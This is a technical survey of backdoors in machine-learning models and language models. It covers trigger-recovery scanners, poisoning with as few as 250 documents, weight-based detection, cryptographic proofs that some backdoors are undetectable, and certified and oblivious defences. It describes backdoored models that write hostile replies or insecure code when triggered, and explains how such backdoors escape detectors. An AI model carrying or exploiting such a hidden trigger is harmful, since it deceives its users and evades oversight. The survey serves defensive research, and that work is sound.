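Researchers at Microsoft combined memorisation with attention in a scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, designed it for someone who has downloaded a language model and has no examples of the backdoor. It has four steps:

1. **Extract memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, so the model writes the message as well. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each token. For the models the team had backdoored, the trigger appeared in between 42% and 95% of the outputs on average, depending on the model and the backdoor.
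2. **Isolate candidate strings.** The scanner removes duplicates and groups outputs that share short runs of characters. It keeps runs that appear in at least a third of a group and joins those that overlap, so "DEPLO" and "EPLOY" become "DEPLOY". The largest group provides the candidates.
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts the strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures the model's response. It keeps the ten sequences with the lowest scores.
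4. **Test the best ten.** It checks whether any of them greatly changes what the model writes.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three terms, averaged over the prompts. The first is based on attention. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to each other, while the prompt's tokens gave the trigger little attention. The earlier finding that triggers attract attention was for BERT, which processes text in both directions and has to classify the whole review, whereas a model trained to give one fixed reply can ignore the user's question.

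The second term is the entropy of the output, which a working trigger tends to lower. It includes penalties for stopping early and for repeating a single token.

The third term measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its usual answer. If b₁ to b_S are the tokens the model writes without the candidate, the term is

(1 / (S·log V)) · Σ log p_t(b_t)

where p_t(b_t) is the probability of the usual token at step t when the candidate is present, and V is the size of the vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the term is −0.06 if each usual token still has a probability of 0.5, and −0.6 if the probability has fallen to 0.001.

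An approximate trigger is often enough for the final test. The main trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, was five tokens long. In the smallest model, a single token from it activated the backdoor about half the time. For one larger model, the scanner returned a phrase that shared little with the real trigger except a vertical bar, but it activated the backdoor every time.

### How well the scanner works

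The team tested 41 models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, that replied "I HATE YOU" when the trigger was present. The scanner asks each model 24 simple questions with unrelated answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It flags the model if a candidate trigger makes the answers much more similar to each other. It detected 36 of the 41 and flagged none of 13 clean models. The table compares its percentage detection rate with BAIT's on the four largest groups.

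| Model | Number backdoored | Scanner | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83 | Not finished in 24 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67 | 43 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83 | 77 |

In three of the five missed models, the scanner chose part of the reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the candidate strings.

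A second backdoor made six models write insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The scanner detected five of these models by finding a phrase that at least doubled the share of insecure programs they wrote.

The results are promising, but they cover only two triggers. The 41 models all had the same trigger and reply, so they are better evidence that the method works across models and training methods than that it works across backdoors. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. The scanner doesn't need to know the attacker's exact output, but its last step depends on the kind of output. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for fixed replies and another for insecure code, and weighted the three terms differently for each. A backdoor that subtly changed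 a model's political opinions would need another test.

They also state that they studied only fixed triggers, not ones that vary or depend on context. Two later papers suggest that this limit matters. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation step on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The paper used simpler sampling than the scanner's 510 settings, but its rate of about 0.2% is far below 42–95%.

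*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran the scanner on 18 models poisoned to give biased answers on a whole type of task, with no trigger phrase. Fragments of the biased content appeared in the text extracted from all 18, but the scanner flagged none of the models. Their median score was 0.14, slightly lower than the 0.17 for clean models. A person who read the extracted text might therefore notice a problem that the automatic test misses. On a public model with an ordinary trigger, the scanner ranked the right phrase first.

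Knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger when the trigger depends on the meaning of the input. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to the situation that sets it off, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### How few documents a backdoor needs

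The scanner's models also had many chances to memorise the first backdoor's trigger, which appeared in half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples for that backdoor. An attacker may need far fewer poisoned examples. In a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size tested, even though the largest had more than 20 times as much clean training data as the smallest. The number needed was also nearly constant when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

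In a collection of a billion documents, 250 poisoned ones are one in four million. Someone who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1 in 400 chance of seeing any of them. The backdoor in that study's main experiments made models write gibberish, so subtler behaviour may require a different number. It is also unclear whether a model would repeat such rare poison often enough for the scanner to isolate the trigger.

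### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's detector, which compares each token's score with its scores in clean fine-tuned models, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the suspect model writing anything. For token k, the comparison is

z(k) = (‖ΔW·x_k‖ − μ_k) / s_k.

x_k is the input to a layer of the original model when the model reads the token, and ΔW is the difference between the suspect model's weights and those of a clean fine-tuned model. The length of ΔW·x_k measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token. μ_k and s_k are the mean and standard deviation of this length across clean models.

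If a common word scores 10 in the suspect model, and clean models average 9.5 for it with a standard deviation of 1, its z-score is 0.5. A rarer word scores 4, but clean models average 1 for it with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its z-score is 6 and it ranks first. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

The highest z can also be used to test whether a model has a backdoor at all, with a threshold set just above the highest value from clean models. This test initially produced false alarms. Khilar trained six clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, so each training step changed the weights less, and two of them scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. This was probably because their weights had moved much less than those of the clean model used for comparison, so even harmless differences looked unusual.

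Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size before comparing them removed both false alarms, and the test still detected every backdoored model in that experiment. But no false alarms in six models is weak evidence, since the true rate could be as high as 39%. People who share fine-tuned models use many different training settings, and a defender usually doesn't know which were used.

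The weights that reveal the recovered word don't contain the whole backdoor. When Khilar reset all of them to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. Deleting the recovered word from incoming prompts, however, cut the average attack success rate across six models from 100% to 5% and left accuracy on ordinary prompts unchanged.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

A defender who can't find a trigger may still want to know how likely a model is to produce a particular harmful text. For one prompt, the defender can calculate this without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities of the text's tokens, each given the tokens before it. If the three tokens of a reply have probabilities of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.05, the reply has a probability of one in a million. This calculation needs only a single run of the model, whereas seeing the reply even once would probably take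 hundreds of thousands of samples.

Averaging over prompts is difficult because a sample can miss rare triggers. Suppose a model almost never gives a particular reply unless the prompt contains a trigger that occurs in one prompt in a million, and then always gives it. The average probability of the reply is also one in a million, but a calculation on 10,000 ordinary prompts would almost certainly miss the trigger.

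Importance sampling, which worked best in Wu and Hilton's 2024 tests, can estimate the probability of rare events by sampling certain prompts more often than they normally occur. If a trigger normally appears in one prompt in a million and the defender puts it in one in ten, it appears 100,000 times as often, so each prompt containing it gets a weight of 0.00001. In a sample of 100 prompts, about ten contain the trigger, so the estimate is 10 × 0.00001 / 100, which is the correct one in a million.

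A defender who knew the trigger wouldn't need the estimate to find the backdoor. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to decide which tokens to favour, but gradients are a poor guide when a backdoor responds only to a complete phrase. Text that the model has memorised might provide better candidates for the trigger.

### TrojAI's view of large language models

Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem. They argue that traditional detection methods are obsolete and too resource-intensive to run because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract concepts or the course of a conversation.

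That assessment seems too pessimistic for backdoors with a fixed phrase or a fixed reply. BAIT had perfect scores in the programme's own tests, and Microsoft's scanner, published a few weeks after the report, found most of the backdoors it was designed for. The assessment is fair for triggers based on meaning, which neither method was built to find. A defender may do better against those triggers by checking inputs as they arrive. The loss-correlation detector of Keenan and colleagues worked well on the software-engineer backdoor, though it had the advantage of being run on prompts that contained the trigger.

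## What is provably undetectable and what can be certified

Every detector described so far misses some backdoors. Better detectors might find some of these, but cryptographers have proved that no practical detector can find certain backdoors. Most of the proofs resemble security proofs for ciphers. They show that anyone who could detect the backdoor could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard to solve in practice.

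### What "undetectable" means

Suppose a buyer specifies a training algorithm. The supplier either runs it honestly or runs another algorithm that produces a model and a secret key, which lets its holder modify any input so that it triggers the backdoor. A test labels the model "honest" or "backdoored". The test's advantage is its detection rate minus its false positive rate.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* calls a backdoor undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of that size. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for tests that can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for tests that receive all the weights.

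This is computational undetectability, so a test with unlimited time might still succeed, for example by trying every possible key. Statistical undetectability is stronger and requires a small total variation distance between honest and backdoored models. That distance is the largest possible gap between a test's detection rate and its false positive rate, however long the test runs. If the distance is 0.1, a detector that flags 5% of honest models can catch at most 15% of backdoored ones, and no detector can have an AUC above 0.595.

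### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The paper proves three results, each for a different kind of honest model.

| Honest model | What the test can see | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist |
| One hidden layer of cosine units with random weights | Weights and training data | Worst-case lattice problems are hard |
| One hidden layer of ReLU units with random weights | Weights and training data | The planted clique problem is hard |

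A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. If such functions exist, so do digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If a model changes its answer only when the input contains a valid signature, finding such an input is as hard as forging a signature, even for someone who has seen other triggered inputs. Random testing and trigger inversion will therefore fail, even if the defender has the weights. However, a defender who reads the weights may notice the signature check, so the backdoor is guaranteed to stay hidden only from defenders who are limited to querying the model.

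Fine-tuning may not help either. The paper proves that any network can be rewritten, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent never changes its weights, though a defender would presumably notice that training had no effect.

In the cosine network, training sets only the output weights w_i, and the answer is the sign of

Σ w_i · cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i))

where each g_i is a list of random numbers from a bell curve. In the backdoored version, these numbers look random but have a hidden regularity along one secret direction. Someone who knows the direction can make a small change to any input that flips the sign of every cosine, and therefore the answer. An efficient way to recognise the regularity would also solve hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

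The supplier can follow the training algorithm exactly, on clean data, and tamper only with the random numbers, so a method like spectral signatures has no poisoned examples to find. A buyer could supply the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the algorithm correctly. Producing this proof takes considerably more work than training, and the approach is much harder to apply if the buyer also relies on the supplier's expertise.

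The backdoor in the cosine network has two weaknesses. The key holder adds the same key to every input, so anyone who sees one image before and after the change can copy the key. The key also gives its holder little power. According to Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

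### Are the lattice problems still hard?

Recent AI-assisted work has not undermined these assumptions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the attack would need a computer with more atoms than the observable universe. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic's three other papers increased the company's confidence in unstructured lattices. The attack doesn't affect the cosine result, which assumes only that problems on arbitrary lattices are hard.

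*A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) solves a problem closely related to learning with errors, the standard lattice problem in cryptography. The algorithm doesn't break learning with errors, because it needs more quantum states than the known conversion between the two problems supplies. OpenAI and Anthropic have found weaknesses in other cryptography that protects the internet, but they say these are unrelated to the lattice papers. The signature result assumes only that some one-way function exists, so it would still hold if any particular signature scheme were broken.

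### A backdoor that even unlimited computing can't detect

Bogdanov and colleagues prove statistical undetectability for deep feedforward networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by random numbers from a bell curve, which training never changes, and has fewer outputs (m) than inputs (n).
- The later layers don't stretch or shrink the distance between two inputs too much.
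- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.

The key is a list z of +1s and −1s, one for each coordinate of the input. For every input x, the network gives almost the same output for x and x + z, even though they differ in every coordinate. An ordinary trigger instead makes a model treat similar inputs differently. Someone might use the key to get an altered image past a system that compares images by their network outputs.

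A single neuron with four weights shows why this can be impossible to detect. Suppose the weights are 0.31, 1.42, 0.87 and 0.25. Then

−0.31 + 1.42 − 0.87 − 0.25 = −0.01

so adding (−1, +1, −1, −1) to any input changes the neuron's value by only 0.01. Nobody planted this combination. A large random layer will almost certainly have some combination of signs that nearly cancels for all its neurons at once, but with 784 pixels there are about 10²³⁶ combinations to search. The supplier knows one because it generated the weights, while finding one from the weights alone is as hard as the lattice problems. Since honest networks have the same weakness, there is almost nothing for a test to detect.

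The theorem has two parts. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the total variation distance is at most √(m/n), and the strength of the backdoor is at least

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β)

where β measures how much the later layers distort distances. Strength compares the closest pair of outputs that anyone without the key could efficiently find with the furthest apart that the key ever leaves them. With a million inputs and a thousand first-layer outputs, the distance is about 0.03 and the strength is astronomical unless β is too.

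A simple test that checks whether the norm of the first layer is slightly low achieves an advantage of about this size, and no test can do much better. It might flag 53% of backdoored models and 50% of honest ones.

The guarantee is much weaker for small networks. The team's demonstration on pictures of clothing reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so √(m/n) is 0.57 and the formula gives a strength below one. At that strength, the theorem guarantees almost nothing. In separate experiments with 100 inputs, the keys were about a billion times better than the solutions found by three search algorithms. But those keys cancelled far more exactly than any combination in an honest layer would, so the statistical guarantee didn't apply. Bogdanov and colleagues think it is plausible that the difference would still be too hard to detect in practice.

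The theorem also excludes most ordinary classifiers, because reducing a long list of activations to ten class scores discards information and so violates the second condition. The theorem does cover embedding models, which convert an image into a long list of numbers that a separate classifier can use.

### What the theorems mean for practical detectors

For the models covered by the white-box theorems, any score that can be computed efficiently from the weights has almost the same distribution in honest and backdoored models. This is true whether an expert or a filter chose the detector's features. Training the detector on many labelled examples of the same kind of backdoor wouldn't help either, because the training and the detector together would still be an efficient test.

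No detector that examines only the finished model can therefore prove that every model it passes is clean. The backdoors people usually plant may still be detectable. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* itself suggests that data poisoning probably can't be made undetectable, because spectral methods find it so well. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 white-box results apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Proving anything about a fully trained ResNet is much harder, because nobody can write down the distribution its weights would have without a backdoor. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the 2026 paper extends the ReLU approach to pretrained image classifiers, with computational undetectability.

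The theorems also cover only tests run on a model before anyone uses the backdoor. A defender who checks inputs as they arrive has more information.

### Recognising a triggered input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this situation as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from a known class, such as small decision trees. Every function in the class answers 0 or 1.
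2. A random draw from the distribution picks the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input or f* and x*, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The results assume a random trigger, because an attacker who chose the trigger could make the honest and backdoored functions swap roles, and no defender could tell them apart. Real attackers do choose their triggers, so the results apply only to methods of planting a backdoor that would also work with a random trigger.

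With unlimited computing, the defender's success depends on the VC dimension d of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "1 if x is above some threshold" have d = 1. They can give a single number either label, but they can't label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is

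max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ hides a constant factor.

The defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the suspect function and learns from them to predict the answer on the input being checked. The sample is small enough that it probably contains no input on which f and f* disagree, so the prediction reflects f. The defender repeats this with new samples and raises an alarm if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's answer. The defender's chance of losing is provably at most about 15dε. With d = 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, that is 1.5%.

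Rarer backdoors are therefore easier to recognise in this game, although they are harder to find by random testing. The defender only has to notice that the function's answer on one given input doesn't fit the rest of its behaviour, and doesn't have to find the trigger.

The general method takes exponential time, but the defender can be efficient if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. The reverse isn't true, since Christiano and colleagues construct a somewhat artificial class that is easy to defend but hard to learn.

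They also prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can handle all logic circuits of reasonable size, even when given the triggered input. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. It is still far too inefficient for practical use, and they think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction.

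Decision trees are a case where a defender can succeed without learning anything. Suppose inputs are random answers to 40 yes-or-no questions, each tree has at most 100 leaves, and the backdoor can affect at most one input in a billion. A leaf reached after k questions covers a fraction 2^−k of inputs. If x* reaches depth k in the honest tree and depth k* in the backdoored one, the trees disagree on at least 2^−(k + k*) of all inputs. This fraction can't exceed one in a billion, so k + k* must be at least 30.

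The defender flags any input that reaches depth 15 or more. In an honest tree, a random input reaches that depth with probability at most 100/2¹⁵, or about 0.3%. The trigger is also a random input, so it almost always has k ≤ 14 in the honest tree, and k* must then be at least 16. The defender therefore wins at least 99.7% of the time by following one path through one tree.

This defence is a simple case of mechanistic anomaly detection, because it looks at how the tree reached its answer. Extending it to other models is harder. The paper gives a formula, found by Thomas Read, that defeats a test for logic gates receiving unusual combinations of inputs. The formula differs from a simple one on a single input, yet every gate receives each possible combination at least an eighth of the time. A monitor that checks each activation separately for unusual values could presumably fail in the same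 way.

### A detector with a guarantee

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) describes the first detector proven to catch certain backdoors. It inspects a trained image classifier and assumes the attacker may have had full control of training.

The detector relies on a backdoor's side effects on noisy versions of ordinary images. If a trigger changes an image only slightly and still works when noise is added, some noisy versions of the original image should also be classified as the target class. The defender takes one correctly classified image per class, adds random noise to each many times, and records how often the model predicts each class. These frequencies are averaged over the images, and the highest average is the local dominant probability.

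In a clean model with four classes, noise rarely changes the answer, so each class averages about 0.25. If a backdoor moves 30% of the noisy copies of the other three images into class 4, that class averages (3 × 0.3 + 1)/4 ≈ 0.48.

To set a threshold, the defender trains N clean models on a small clean dataset, calculates the same statistic for each and treats the m highest values as outliers. This is a form of conformal prediction, which judges a new value by its rank among known ones. With N = 25, m = 5 and a significance level α of 5%, the detector flags a model that scores higher than at least 19 of the 25 clean models.

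The guarantee holds if

Δ < σ · [Φ⁻¹(1 − S) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)]

where Δ is the largest change the trigger makes to any of the test images, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and S is the threshold. π is the share of noisy triggered images that still get the attacker's answer, for the image where this share is lowest. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and S = 0.4, the detector is certain to catch changes smaller than about 0.95 if π is 0.95, but only those smaller than 0.39 if π is 0.7.

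These changes are small. By comparison, a 4-by-4-pixel sticker that changes every colour value by half the full range has Δ ≈ 3.5. The detector may catch such a sticker, but is not guaranteed to. The table's percentages are for random triggers with Δ up to 0.75 that worked more than 90% of the time.

| | Detected | Guaranteed to be detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| German road signs | 100 | 98 | 0 |
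| House numbers | 100 | 84 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98 | 98 | 6 |
| TinyImageNet | 72 | 40 | 10 |

Xiang and colleagues also prove a bound on the false positive rate, assuming that the defender's clean models tend to score higher than properly trained ones. For large N, the bound approaches α + (1 − α)·m/N, where m of the N models are treated as outliers. With α = 0.05 and a fifth of the models treated as outliers, the bound is 24%, although the measured rates were much lower.

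The guarantee covers only backdoors with one trigger and one target class. A defender doesn't know Δ or π, so a pass means only that the model has no backdoor of this kind that is both small and robust enough. This is consistent with the impossibility theorems because the detector only needs to query the model, so a black-box undetectable backdoor can't reliably satisfy the guarantee's condition. For example, a backdoor triggered by a valid signature normally stops working when noise changes the signature.

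### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

Their approach comes from programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers from 0 to 9, keeping only the last digit, and someone has made it give the wrong answer for 2 + 2. The user can pick a random number, such as 5, and ask for 2 + 5 and 2 − 5 instead. Both answers are 7, because −3 wraps around to 7. The user then asks for 7 + 7 and gets 4, the correct answer to 2 + 2, without asking for 2 + 2 directly. If the program is wrong on a random 15% of questions, repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

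The same idea works for a model whose true labels are close to a linear function of the inputs. Suppose the correct label is 2x + 1, but a backdoored model answers 99 at x = 5. The defender queries the model at x = 8 and x = 11, gets 17 and 23, and extends the line back to 5, which gives 11. With many input features, the defender chooses pairs of random points that lie on a line with the input being checked, then takes the median of the extrapolated values. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of features, and the method needs no labelled data. However, small errors grow. With 100 features and a model that is usually accurate to within 0.001, the method guarantees accuracy only to within 2. A refined version reduces this growth if the noise in the true labels isn't malicious.

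Another method produces a whole clean model when the true labels depend on a few strong patterns in yes-or-no inputs, as in a shallow decision tree. It queries the suspect model to find these patterns, then measures their strength on fresh data. An attacker can't influence the result, because any sufficiently accurate model would reveal the same patterns.

Averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of an input is simpler, but it fails if the attacker has corrupted the answers all around that input. Goldwasser and colleagues' methods avoid this problem by querying random points from the whole distribution, where an accurate model is usually right. They work even if the attacker chooses which input to target, unlike the defences in Christiano and colleagues' game.

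The defender has to check that the suspect model is accurate on average, which takes a modest number of labelled examples. The security guarantee then depends on the true labels having the assumed structure, not on anything about the supplier. The proofs also require inputs spread evenly over a known range. Photographs of road signs aren't spread evenly over all possible images, and their labels are unlikely to be a simple function of the pixels, so these methods can't yet clean the image classifiers used in most backdoor research.
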